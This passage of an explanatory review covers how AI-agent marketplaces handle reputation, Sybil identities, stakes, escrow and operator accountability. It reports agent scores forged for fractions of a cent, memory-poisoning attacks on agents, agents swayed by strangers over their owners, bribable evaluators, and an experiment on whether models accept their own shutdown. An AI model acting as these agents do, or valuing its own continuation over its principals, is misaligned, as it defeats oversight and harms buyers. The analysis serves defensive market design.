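| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
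| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

About 12,000 of the more than 170,000 registered agents, or 7 per cent, declared a usable service. Most of the others were placeholders or copies of a template.

The top 1 per cent of accounts held 58.5 per cent of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9 per cent on Base. Just 446 transactions created almost half of Ethereum's agents. But some accounts had innocent reasons for holding many agents. An account linked to the platform Nookplot, for example, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

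Ownership looked much more even on BNB Smart Chain, where the top 1 per cent of owners held 12.1 per cent of agents. But 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on that chain, had the same description, which called each a multi-chain trading agent. They may belong to thousands of customers of one popular tool or to far fewer operators, and the number of accounts isn't enough to tell which.

### The price of a reputation

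The registry averages the ratings and sets almost no limit on their size, so a single rating can move any score to any value. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, one more rating of $(n+1)t - nm$ brings the average to $t$. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to 0.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would not help much, because most agents have so few ratings. The median agent would need only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents, depending on the chain, would need five or fewer. The cost in the table is therefore the network fee for one rating. An agent with many ratings would have more protection, but an attacker could still halve the score of the most-rated agent with about 1,550 ratings of 0, which would cost roughly 4 dollars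 at the fee on Base.

These prices give an estimate of $C$. On Base, forging a high score typically costs about a quarter of a cent. Among agents whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents, about 259 times as much. If buyers relied on these scores, almost any theft would be profitable. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether manipulated scores had cost anyone money, so it is unknown whether buyers do rely on them.

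### Tracing reviewers to a common owner

A new account needs a little money to pay its first fee, and the blockchain records which account sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced the first payment each reviewer received back to its source, through intermediate accounts if necessary, and treated reviewers with the same source as one group. They also merged groups on different blockchains if the same account had funded both.

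The method can flag innocent people. When somebody withdraws money from a cryptocurrency exchange into a new account, the exchange becomes that account's first funder, so two strangers who use the same exchange can look like one operator. Xiong and colleagues ignored funders that are programs on the blockchain, but they don't describe a similar filter for exchanges, which often pay out from ordinary accounts. Paying a friend's first fee would also link the two of them. The share of reviewers flagged may therefore be too high.

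But the flagged ratings look automated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on the chain. Of their ratings, 73.2 per cent gave a score of 70, and 6,295 arrived within one 24-hour period. Customers of an exchange would be unlikely to rate agents this way. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers wrote 90 ratings of three agents, nearly all of them 100.

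Other evidence doesn't depend on funding. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file, so their reviewers had no listed service to judge. At least 93.8 per cent of Base's reviewers had never made the type of payment that x402 uses there. For 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. If the ratings on both chains measured quality, the scores should agree at least roughly.

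The method can also miss fakes. An operator could fund each account with a separate withdrawal from a different exchange, or pay through a program. On Base, one operator used a program to fund 80 reviewer accounts, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one of the accounts then became inactive. Xiong and colleagues identified this group by tracing the program's payments back to the account behind them. Other operators can read how the group was traced and take more care.

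Accounts that share an owner are not necessarily dishonest. For example, a company that monitors agents might test them from several accounts. A buyer should still count that company's opinion only once.

The effect of flagged ratings on scores varied by blockchain. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers wrote less than half the ratings but concentrated on the agents a buyer would consider. Among rated agents with a declared service, 81 per cent had flagged ratings, and removing these lowered scores by a median of 15.9 points where other ratings remained. On BNB Smart Chain, removing flagged ratings raised the remaining scores by a median of 9.1 points. Attacks on competitors might explain the increase, but so might software that gives nearly every agent a score of 70.

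### How far the proposed repairs go

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry hide agents that don't work, set a fixed scale for each type of rating, and replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed average. They also recommend limiting how much one reviewer can contribute, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

These changes would protect against a single absurd rating, but an attacker could still use many accounts, which are cheap to create. To control a median, the attacker needs about as many ratings as honest reviewers have given. On Base, this again costs roughly 4 dollars for the most-rated agent and a cent or two for the typical agent.

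Another recommendation is to accept only ratings that refer to a real payment or task. ERC-8004 already has an optional field for proof of payment, but nothing checks it, and on Base, reviewers who filled it in were flagged as often as the rest. A checked proof would be better, but an operator can still buy from itself. If one of its accounts pays another 100 dollars, the operator loses only the fees. If a platform kept 2 per cent of every payment, 100 dollars of fake sales would cost 2 dollars. Weighting ratings by the amount paid, which Xiong and colleagues also suggest, therefore deters fake ratings only as far as the fees make them expensive.

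They also propose that influencing a score should cost more when the score protects more value, for example through a stake that a dishonest reviewer loses. They recommend grouping reviewers by funding source or verified identity, limiting each group's influence, and barring an owner's group from rating that owner's agents. Grouping comes closest to solving Douceur's problem because it tries to count owners instead of accounts. But funding sources are only a rough guide to ownership, and operators would start to hide them once ratings depended on them.

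### Rating systems that expect fake raters

Some designs from 2026 assume that many raters will lie. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Scores run from 0 to 1. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero, so buyers can tell it apart from an average one. The fewer ratings an agent has, the closer its score stays to 0.5, so a single rating, even the worst possible, lowers a new agent's score only to 0.46.

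This limits the effect of a single rating, but one operator can submit many. Ten of the lowest possible ratings in a row lower the score to 0.18, whether they come from ten unhappy customers or one competitor with ten accounts. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, groups that praised each other were easy to detect as long as they were a minority. As the share of agents that gave everyone else the lowest score approached half, the system began to flag nearly all the honest agents as bad. If identities are free, one operator can create enough of them to form a majority.

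Ratings in Cairn also lose half their weight every three days, because services change and old reports go stale. An agent that receives 20 of the worst possible ratings drops to a score of about 0.10, but if nobody rates it again, it is back at 0.47 after two weeks. A cheat could recover almost the standing of a newcomer by waiting, without changing its name. Shunning agents with low scores doesn't solve this, since nobody then produces new evidence against them. When the simulated agents dealt only with partners that had good scores, detection of persistent liars nearly stopped.

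*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) proposes MagMell, a system for ranking researchers and papers. It computes several separate signals of merit and uses the lowest. Someone with signals of 9, 8 and 2 scores 2, so using fake praise to raise the 9 doesn't help. An attacker has to raise every signal, and Prost tries to choose signals so that inflating one exposes the attacker on another. In simulations with artificial data, networks of fake identities lost rank once they grew beyond a small size. But the ranking of honest authors also became less accurate, and nobody has yet built the system.

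A rating can also carry more weight if somebody has checked the work. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose weighting each result by how rigorous the check was, with an expert's review counting for more than an automated scan. They would also keep a separate record for each type of work, so that an agent couldn't use a reputation for easy debugging jobs to win a security audit. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) likewise divide reputation by topic. Separate records make it harder to use a reputation from small deals to win a big one, but they don't stop an operator from forging each record.

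Chishti and colleagues recognise that agents and their checkers might collude, and suggest assigning checkers at random, but they have not tested their proposal. Random assignment works if most of the checkers are independent. If one operator runs half of them, three randomly chosen checkers will all belong to it about one time in eight. If it adds 9,000 identities to a pool of 1,000 honest checkers, that will happen 73 per cent of the time.

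Two other common defences are to limit how much each identity can do and to make reputation easier to lose than to gain. Prost finds that these also work only if getting a new identity takes some money or effort.

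## Entry fees, deposits and escrow

If every new name costs money, identity resets and Sybil identities become less attractive. Friedman and Resnick consider an entry fee as an alternative to dues. With a fee, members cooperate with newcomers from the first round, and a cheater who wants a new name has to pay again. Unlike a deposit, a fee doesn't need an authority to decide who cheated.

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player gains 1 by cheating once. If one member in ten leaves each round, a cheater has a 0.9 chance of staying and having to pay for a new name. A fee of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, is therefore enough to deter cheating.

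The group could divide each round's fees among everyone who took part in the previous round, so that members would, on average, get back what they had paid. Friedman and Resnick object that some members would stay only to collect the payments, and that members who expect to leave early would not recover their fee. AI agents would make both problems worse. An operator could keep a retired agent making one trivial deal per round and collect about twice the agent's fee after 20 rounds. An agent launched for a single job would get back about a tenth of its fee.

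The group can avoid these problems by giving the fees to charity or letting the platform keep them. The fee is then a real cost, which is a greater burden for some members than for others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a unit of money is worth as much to a poor member as a unit of payoff in the game, but only a hundredth as much to a rich one. To deter the rich member from cheating, the fee $F$ has to satisfy $0.9 \times 0.01 \times F \ge 1$, so it must be about 111. But a poor member expects to gain only 10 from its whole membership, ten rounds at 1 each, so that fee would keep the poor out. With a fee of 5, the poor would join and behave, but a rich member could cheat and buy a new name every round, gaining 1 each time for a fee worth only 0.05 to it.

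Like dues, a fixed fee does not deter an agent that handles much larger deals than the others or cheats many buyers at once under one name.

### Lending to borrowers with free accounts

A borrower who can open new accounts freely can default on a loan and borrow again from a new account. Lenders normally prevent this by asking for collateral or proof of identity. In *Credit and Anonymity*, Schneider and Taudien (2024) show that lending can work without either. In their model, everybody can see an account's repayment history, but nobody knows who owns the account. A borrower meets at most one lender per period and is due to repay before the period ends. Lenders refuse any account that has defaulted and lend very little to an account with no history, so a defaulter has to start again with small loans.

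Lending collapses if lenders offer as much as each borrower would be willing to repay. Suppose an account becomes established after one repaid loan. A borrower repays if an established account is worth enough more than a new one, and that difference is the same whether the borrower's current account is new or established. Borrowers with new accounts could therefore borrow as much as those with established ones. But then an established account would have no advantage, so nobody would repay and nobody would lend.

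New accounts must therefore get smaller loans than their owners would repay. A borrower and lender would both gain from a larger loan, just as new partners gain by skipping a slow start. Schneider and Taudien suggest that lenders could treat any account that asks for more than its limit as a defaulter, which would require all lenders to apply the same rule.

The restriction on new accounts can be severe. Suppose a loan of size $x$ costs the lender $x$ and is worth $2\sqrt{x}$ to the borrower, so the ideal size is 1. If borrowers find a lender in every period and weight each period at 0.9 of the one before, the best scheme that treats an account as established after one repaid loan lends 0.81 to established accounts and only 0.002 to new ones. Borrowers end up with about 10 per cent less than if every loan were the ideal size.

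Charging for accounts removes the need for tiny first loans. If a platform collects the fees and shares them among active accounts, a borrower will repay up to the fee plus one period's share. With one borrower in ten leaving per period, a fee of 90 and a share of 10 support a loan of 100. The fee is almost as large as the loan, but the borrower pays it once and can borrow again every period. Borrowers default if the fee is too low and stay away if it is too high. Schneider and Taudien find that the best scheme with fees allows larger loans than the best scheme with free accounts. All borrowers in their model have the same means, so it doesn't address the problem of rich and poor members.

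The limit of one lender per period matters more for agents, because a program could open a thousand accounts and approach a thousand lenders in the same second. Schneider and Taudien concede that with unlimited lenders, borrowers would open unlimited accounts and no debt would be safe. They conjecture, but do not prove, that any cost of approaching an extra lender would prevent this.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes that agents without assets pledge their reputation as collateral. Reputation can secure a loan only up to the earnings an agent would lose by switching to a new name, which are zero when newcomers are treated the same as established agents.

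### Deposits that grow with the business

A deposit, unlike a fixed fee, can grow with the amount an agent could steal. Gatta and colleagues include such a deposit, or *stake*, in their model, where a better reputation brings an agent more business. An agent caught cheating loses its stake. The table defines the quantities and gives an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ | Business entrusted to the agent in a period | $10,000 |
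| $\theta$ | Share of it the agent can steal | 0.5 |
| $f$ | Fee for honest service, as a share of $v$ | 0.05 |
| $\kappa_R$ | Cost of starting again after cheating | $1,000 |
| $\kappa_S$ | Stake, as a share of $v$ | to be found |
| $a$ | Cost of tying up each dollar staked for a period | 0.02 |

A cheat takes $\theta v$ and loses its stake and the cost of starting again. An honest agent earns its fee minus the cost of tying up the stake. If only the current period counts, the two come out equal when

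$$\kappa_S = \frac{\theta - f - \kappa_R/v}{1-a}.$$

The stake has to deter the agent even when it is busiest, so $v$ is set at its highest possible value. If that is 10,000 dollars, the stake in the example is 0.35/0.98 of that, or 3,571 dollars (about 36 per cent). An agent that cheats would steal 5,000 dollars, lose the stake and spend 1,000 on starting again, leaving it 429. An honest agent would earn 500 in fees and pay 71 for the capital, which also leaves 429. The formula omits an honest agent's cost of doing the work, so the stake should be somewhat larger.

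It also leaves out future income, which is reasonable only if a new identity soon earns as much as the old one. Otherwise a smaller stake is enough.

In Gatta and colleagues' numerical example, an agent can steal 70 per cent of its business, earns a 6 per cent fee, and pays 5 per cent of the maximum volume to start again. With a capital cost of 3 per cent, the one-period formula gives a required stake of 61 per cent. If the agent instead weights each period at 0.9 of the one before, and a cheat has to restart with 1 per cent of the maximum volume and hardly ever recovers, their formula for slowly changing reputations implies that a stake of about 8 per cent is enough. The right stake therefore depends heavily on how quickly a new name can win business, and it is close to the higher figure where names are nearly free and newcomers are welcome.

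Without any stake, the same agent can be expected to stay honest while it is small and cheat once it handles more than about 45 per cent of the maximum volume. A good reputation makes it more dangerous because it gains more by stealing 70 per cent of one period's business than by collecting a 6 per cent fee for ever, which is worth only 60 per cent if each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If that weight were 0.95, the fees would be worth 120 per cent and a better reputation would make the agent safer. Agents with frequent customers have more reason to care about the future, so those with large but infrequent orders need the most monitoring.

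In Gatta and colleagues' numerical results, larger stakes generally shrink the range of reputations at which cheating is worthwhile. But a larger stake also reduces an honest agent's profit in every future period, so it can make a busy agent more tempted to cheat if the cost of capital exceeds the rate at which the agent discounts the future. Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputations change slowly, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the fee exceeds the cost of capital. They leave open what happens when stakes are so large that honest business loses money.

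Stakes can also make honest service worse. In the model, an agent works harder because a better reputation brings more business. A stake makes that business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to make the effort. In the example above, a 36 per cent stake reduces the margin from 5 per cent to about 4.3 per cent. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, preferably in an asset that earns a return while it is locked up.

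Their model assumes that a cheat always loses its stake. If this happens only a share $d$ of the time, the denominator in the one-period formula becomes $d - a$. The stake in the 10,000-dollar example then rises from 36 to 45 per cent at $d = 0.8$, and to 73 per cent at $d = 0.5$. The agent must also not back several deals with the same deposit. An 8-dollar deposit like the one in Lei and colleagues' market deters one fraud worth 2 dollars, but not twenty such frauds at once.

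### Holding the payment until the work is done

In escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's money and releases it when the seller has delivered. An agent selling weather data isn't paid if it doesn't send the data, however many identities it uses. Sellers don't need any capital, so escrow suits agents that exist for a single job.

Without escrow, the order of payment and delivery decides who bears the risk. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran the reference software for x402 and deliberately made payments or services fail. When the service worked before the payment settled, it went unpaid in both test cases. When the buyer paid first, the service was always paid, but in both test cases the buyer paid for work that was never done.

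*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which is still a draft, specifies an escrow for agents. A client creates a job and names an evaluator to judge the work. Once the client and provider agree on a price, the client pays it into the escrow. The provider then submits a reference to the finished work, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of a file. The evaluator can approve the job, which pays the provider, or reject it, which refunds the client. The client also gets the money back if the evaluator does neither before a deadline, and there is no way to appeal any of these outcomes.

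After paying in, the client can no longer withdraw the money on its own, which protects the provider. But the specification allows a client to name itself as evaluator. It can then take the work, reject it and get its money back, and a client with disposable identities can do this repeatedly. In the *ERC-8183* discussion on the developers' forum, one participant asked why the client can't release the money itself, which would be faster when nobody disputes the work. Letting clients approve work but not reject it would be as fast, without letting them take work without paying.

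Friedman and Resnick noted in 2001 that escrow services have significant transaction costs, and this is still true for very small deals. An ERC-8183 job takes at least five transactions: to create the job, set the price, deposit the money, submit the work and approve it. If each transaction cost as much as posting a rating on Base, about a quarter of a cent, escrow would cost more than a one-cent forecast. The buyer also can't use the money until the evaluator decides or the deadline passes, and the reference software sets that deadline more than five minutes ahead.

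Agents already use escrow on the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace where every job settles through one shared contract. Xiong and colleagues found that providers there typically receive their money at an address other than the wallet they declare in the ERC-8004 registry. A buyer who looks up the declared wallet will therefore usually miss the provider's escrowed jobs.

### Who judges the work

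An escrow's reliability depends on how the decision to release the money is made. Sun and colleagues tested three ways of making that decision, using ERC-8183's escrow on a private copy of a blockchain. The provider had to compute a document's fingerprint, which a program can check exactly. The researchers staged wrong submissions and silent or hostile evaluators, so their results do not measure how often escrow fails in practice.

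| Who decides | Wrong work paid | Correct work paid |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, without any check | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that only the evaluator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The program stopped payments for wrong work, but honest providers sometimes went unpaid unless they could start the check themselves. If they couldn't, an evaluator could wait until the deadline passed and let the client get the refund.

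Most work can't be tested that exactly. Sun and colleagues asked 14 language models to judge 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. By the human ratings, 48 answers were good enough and 72 were not. Qwen3.5 2B, a small model, approved 57 of the 72 poor answers and failed to approve 4 of the good ones. The larger Qwen3.6 Plus approved 16 poor answers but failed to approve 25 good ones. When the researchers passed the models' decisions through the escrow, all 3,840 settlements followed those decisions, including the mistaken ones.

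Suppose a market uses a judge like Qwen3.6 Plus, which accepts worthless work as often as it accepted the poor answers. A seller that submits junk at no cost would be paid 22 per cent of the time, and could keep trying under new names. Making junk unprofitable would require a deposit of about 29 per cent of the price, forfeited after each rejection. But the judge would also reject about half of honest sellers' good work, so they would break even only if the work cost them less than a third of the price. Stronger judges would reduce this loss, and models have improved since, but the amount of honest work the market can support still depends on the judge's errors.

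Adding judges helps less than one might expect because models tend to make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues approved an answer only if two models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, agreed. Qwen alone had approved 19 poor answers, and the pair approved 17. Gemma gave no usable verdict on the other two, and it never rejected an answer that Qwen had wrongly approved. With a third model, the committee approved 13 poor answers if all three had to agree, but 34 if a majority was enough.

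If the judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, a committee of $n$ is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred judges are worth about two.

Evaluators can also be dishonest. *SoK* (2026), a security survey by Mao and colleagues, lists several ways to corrupt one. A provider can bribe it, one operator can secretly run both the provider and the evaluator, or an attacker can fill the pool of evaluators with its own identities. Sun and colleagues note that an evaluator with no deposit will accept any bribe larger than the future income it risks. An evaluator with a new identity may have almost no future income to lose, which puts it in the same position as the weather seller.

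Evaluators can post deposits too. If a fraud brings in $g$, $t$ evaluators have to approve it, and each false approval costs its author a bond of $b$ with probability $d$, Sun and colleagues' condition for deterring bribery is

$$b > \frac{g}{t\,d}.$$

If three evaluators check a 300-dollar job and each false approval has a 50 per cent chance of being proved, each evaluator's bond must exceed 200 dollars to protect the job. Together, the evaluators tie up more than 600 dollars to protect 300. Evaluators that can lose their bonds for approving bad work but not for rejecting good work also have a reason to reject whenever they are unsure.

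On the *ERC-8183* forum thread, another participant proposed drawing evaluators at random, with larger deposits giving a greater chance of selection. This prevents the client from choosing a friendly evaluator and removes the advantage of Sybil identities, because an operator with a tenth of all deposits gets about a tenth of the places, whether it uses one name or a thousand. An operator with enough money can still corrupt the pool, so the rules still favour rich operators.

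### Harm beyond the deposit

Escrow protects the price of a job, which may be much smaller than the harm an agent can do. Suppose a client pays an agent 5 dollars to exchange 1,000 dollars into another currency. Crapis and colleagues describe an optional extension for such jobs, in which the agent receives the 1,000 dollars as soon as the client funds the job. The agent has to deposit the exchanged money before the evaluator can approve the job. But if the agent never submits anything, it keeps the 1,000 dollars, and the client recovers only the 5-dollar fee.

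To close the gap, the provider could post a deposit of 1,000 dollars before receiving the money. This protects the client, but an agent that can spare that much may not need the job. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) instead proposes holding the service fee in escrow, tracking the client's funds separately and letting the client pay a premium for insurance. Insurance spreads a loss over many clients, so no single agent has to post the full amount. Friedman and Resnick warn that insurance also makes the insured less careful, and an insurer that can't recognise returning cheats has to charge honest newcomers for the losses those cheats cause.

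Other harms leave a judge nothing to inspect. An agent hired to summarise a client's contracts can deliver a perfect summary and also sell the contracts to a competitor. The evaluator approves the work, the escrow pays, and the agent withdraws its deposit before anybody learns of the leak. The market could hold deposits longer, but that would raise capital costs for every honest agent and help only if evidence eventually appeared. If one theft in twenty were ever discovered, the one-period formula in the 10,000-dollar example would require a stake nearly twelve times the value of the business the agent handles.

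## Tying an agent to someone who can be held to account

If an agent leaks a client's contracts, that client needs someone it can hold to account, and other clients need a record that remains after the agent is gone. So it matters whether a market attaches its records to agents, to their signing keys, or to the people who run them.

### Why ratings may not fit agents

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation can't discipline language-model agents because it depends on eight conditions, which four features of agents break.

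An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools, stored memories and the software that connects them, and its operator can replace any of these while keeping the same name. Its persona can also change. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that telling a model to play a particular character can make its output up to six times as toxic.

An AI agent's memory can be separated from it, because the model doesn't change as it works and whatever it remembers sits in a file that others can edit. In one attack, outsiders planted false memories in agents with a 98.2 per cent success rate just by sending them queries. An agent that reads in its context that somebody has punished it may write an apology, but it loses the lesson when the context resets. Agents are also easy to copy, so an expelled agent can be running again in seconds.

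The middle column of the table gives Hu and colleagues' diagnosis. The last column covers how well the same conditions would hold up if the record belonged to an operator that everyone could recognise.

| Condition | What breaks it in agents | Would a known operator meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rated party persists | Replaceable parts, easy copying | Yes |
| A new identity is costly | Replaceable parts, easy copying | Only if the operator can't rename itself |
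| Past conduct predicts future conduct | Changeable persona, replaceable parts | Partly |
| The same parties deal repeatedly | Changeable persona, replaceable parts | Yes, across all its agents |
| Others can observe the conduct | Changeable persona, replaceable parts | Only if they know which agents it runs |
| Both sides remember | Detachable memory, easy copying | Yes |
| Penalties hurt | Detachable memory, easy copying | Yes, through lost income |
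| Others learn from the penalties | Detachable memory, easy copying | Yes |

### What the operator has to lose

The strongest reply to Hu and colleagues is that the operator bears the loss even if the agent doesn't. An operator whose agent loses customers can rewrite the agent's instructions, change its model or shut it down. Every term in the deterrence condition is income that goes to the operator, so the condition doesn't require the agent to suffer. Similarly, companies replace their staff and products but still care about their reputations, which Hu and colleagues explain by pointing to the shareholders and executives who suffer the consequences of a scandal.

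A reputation can help buyers predict what a seller will do and give the seller a reason to behave well. Friedman and Resnick say their theory concerns reputations as motivators, not as signals of skill. Swapping an agent's parts mostly makes the prediction less reliable. If an operator earns good ratings with an expensive model and then switches to a cheap one, the old ratings mislead the next few buyers. But new ratings lower the score, and the operator loses business it had worked for, like any seller who cuts quality.

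Hu and colleagues accept this reply only for simple cases, such as a company that runs its own agent. They think it weakens as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the top takes the blame for conduct they neither understood nor controlled. They think it fails entirely when nobody is at the top, as with abandoned agents that are still running or agents that earn the money for their own servers. They expect the web to move toward such agents.

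*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates long chains of delegation with an invented case. A user lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents, and an agent somewhere in the chain approves a route through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that gave the approval. Even an owner who can be traced may be abroad, dead or penniless. A careful owner can't foresee everything an agent will do, just as a shop can't foresee every crime by its employees.

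There is some evidence that real agents drift from their owners in this way. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that did not reliably behave as if they answered to their owner, but tried to satisfy whatever social cues they received, including requests from other people. This is a serious problem for a court deciding who is to blame, but less so for a buyer, who only needs to know how the operator's agents tend to behave. If strangers can easily talk an operator's agents into cheating, the operator should have a bad record even if it didn't want them to cheat.

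Hu and colleagues would rather constrain agents in advance by cryptographically binding an agent's identity to its exact configuration, monitoring the agent constantly and stopping it automatically when it deviates. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, similarly suggest binding together four elements: a fingerprint of the model, a profile of its usual behaviour, a key, and a signed delegation from a responsible person. The behaviour profile should expose an operator that registers one model and secretly runs another.

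Under Hu and colleagues' proposal, any change to an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. Unless that evaluation is demanding, an agent that cheats could clear its record by editing one line of its instructions. An honest agent that saved a memory after every job would always be treated as a newcomer. A market could avoid both problems by using the fingerprint to warn buyers that an agent has changed, while attaching the record of offences to the operator.

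### Whether models protect their own future

If no operator is accountable for an agent, a penalty has to influence the agent itself. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested how three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1, weigh their own future against that of other instances. Each model read that it was one of many instances earning credits by doing tasks on a platform. Upkeep cost 10 credits per round, and the platform would permanently shut down any instance whose balance fell below zero.

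The model then chose between two packages of work, each with set pay for itself and for another instance. In one test it had 9 credits, so a task paying 1 credit would just keep it running. The alternative paid it nothing, which meant shutdown, but gave the other instance 10,000 credits. In another test, the other instance faced shutdown, and the model could either save it or take 100 credits for itself. Perrault and Wilder also measured how many of its own credits a model would give up for each credit the other received.

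They described the other instance in seven ways. It could be the model's "own continuation", with the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the same context, or a "fork" with the same weights and context. Apart from those labels, the two descriptions were equivalent. The remaining descriptions were:

- the same model with a different history
- a different model
- a different model with similar goals
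- a different model with similar capabilities
- an unknown model that had mostly spent its spare credits on video games

GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and credits for others less. It often accepted shutdown so that its continuation could have 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for any other instance, including the fork. It also often accepted its continuation's shutdown in return for 100 credits. Its choices seemed to depend on the total credits it and its continuation would hold, not on which of them survived.

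Claude Fable 5.1 treated almost every instance generously. It valued their credits as much as its own and accepted its own shutdown to keep them running, though it was less protective of the instance that played video games. In one variant it refused to answer 43 of 48 requests, so the result for that variant rests on five answers.

When the prompt said that future partners would see every choice, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave more credits and better tasks to instances unlike themselves. Publicity made little difference to Fable's choices. Reputation can therefore influence some models directly, but the agents in this experiment only chose how generous to be and had no chance to cheat a customer.

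Threatening an agent's future may be an unreliable way to discipline it. Whether the prompt said "continuation" or "fork" changed whether GPT-5.6 Sol would give up its existence, and in a market the operator writes the prompt. If an operator describes a renamed copy as the agent's continuation, the agent may care little about losing its old name. Shutting down one instance may be an equally weak threat if a copy keeps the money. A penalty that reduces the copies' combined earnings looks more promising.

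Perrault and Wilder caution that current models' dispositions change easily with the framing and may not carry over to other settings. The models may also have treated the exercise as a test. That possibility came up in 19 per cent of GLM 5.3's ordinary responses, and in 46 per cent when the prompt described the exercise as an evaluation.

### One name per person without naming anyone

If the operator is the right party to hold to account, it needs an identity that it can't replace. Checking everybody's passport would achieve that but would greatly reduce their privacy. Friedman and Resnick's *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*, a single name per community, protects privacy better because the issuer never learns whose name is whose. The procedure uses a technique called a blind signature and has five steps.

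1. A member creates a new pair of cryptographic keys. The public key will be her name in the community, and the private key lets her sign messages under that name.
2. She disguises the public key by multiplying it by a secret random number, signs the result with the key of her true identity and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks who she is and that she has no certified name in this community yet. It then signs the disguised key.
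4. She removes the random number, which leaves a valid signature by the issuer on her new public key.
5. She shows this certificate to other members, who can verify the issuer's signature.

Friedman and Resnick compare a blind signature to a sealed envelope containing a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The issuer signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which the issuer has never read.

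A toy version of the RSA method, which many such systems use, shows why this works. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it. Suppose the member's name is 5 and her random number is 2. She computes $5 \times 2^3 = 40$ and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer computes $7^7$ and sends back the remainder, 28. She divides by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature because $14^3 = 2{,}744$ leaves 5, her name. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and other names with other random numbers would have produced the same 7. Real keys have hundreds of digits.

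Members can then cooperate with certified names under the simple rule for permanent names, and defect against all others. Certification is voluntary, but declining it in effect signals that a member may want to disappear. If one member in ten leaves each round, the group avoids the 5 per cent loss that dues would cause. The same rule deals with ownerless agents, because a market can refuse any agent that can't show a certificate without finding out who is behind it.

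The issuer can still guess who owns a new name if it appears minutes after somebody requested one, so members should wait a random time before using theirs. The issuer also has a monopoly, because a person could get a name from each of several competing issuers unless they shared their lists. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the issuer's role on agreed terms and auditing the winner.

A community also has to decide how much one name should cover. A single name for all online auctions would give buyers a longer record and stop a cheat from starting over on another site. But in Friedman and Resnick's example, it would also link a seller's children's toys to the same seller's sex toys.

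Losing a key is a harder problem because the issuer doesn't know which name it signed for that member, so it can't cancel the old one. If it certifies a second name for everyone who reports a loss, cheats will falsely report losses, but if it refuses, an honest member who loses a key can never return.

### Proving that an operator is a person

Friedman and Resnick's issuer has to know that nobody has two true identities. Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, object to using phone numbers or credit cards for this, because some people have several and others have none. They propose relying instead on each person having only one body. On the same day each year, local groups would hold parties and give everyone who came a certificate and a hand stamp that takes days to wear off. The certificate would allow one account on each participating website.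 Nobody would have to show identity papers, and Ford and Strauss expect costs like those of an election, typically 1 to 3 dollars per voter in developed countries.

Yearly certificates solve the problem of lost keys, but they mean a ban lasts only until the next party, so someone who cheats the day before loses almost nothing. Organisers could also issue themselves extra certificates, so websites would have to choose which groups of organisers to trust.

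Newer designs are called personhood credentials. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who has not enrolled before, and the credential then stays on that person's phone. For each website, the phone can derive a pseudonym that stays the same on that site but differs on every other. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential, without revealing which one. The site can refuse a second account and make a ban last, and two sites can't tell that they have the same visitor.

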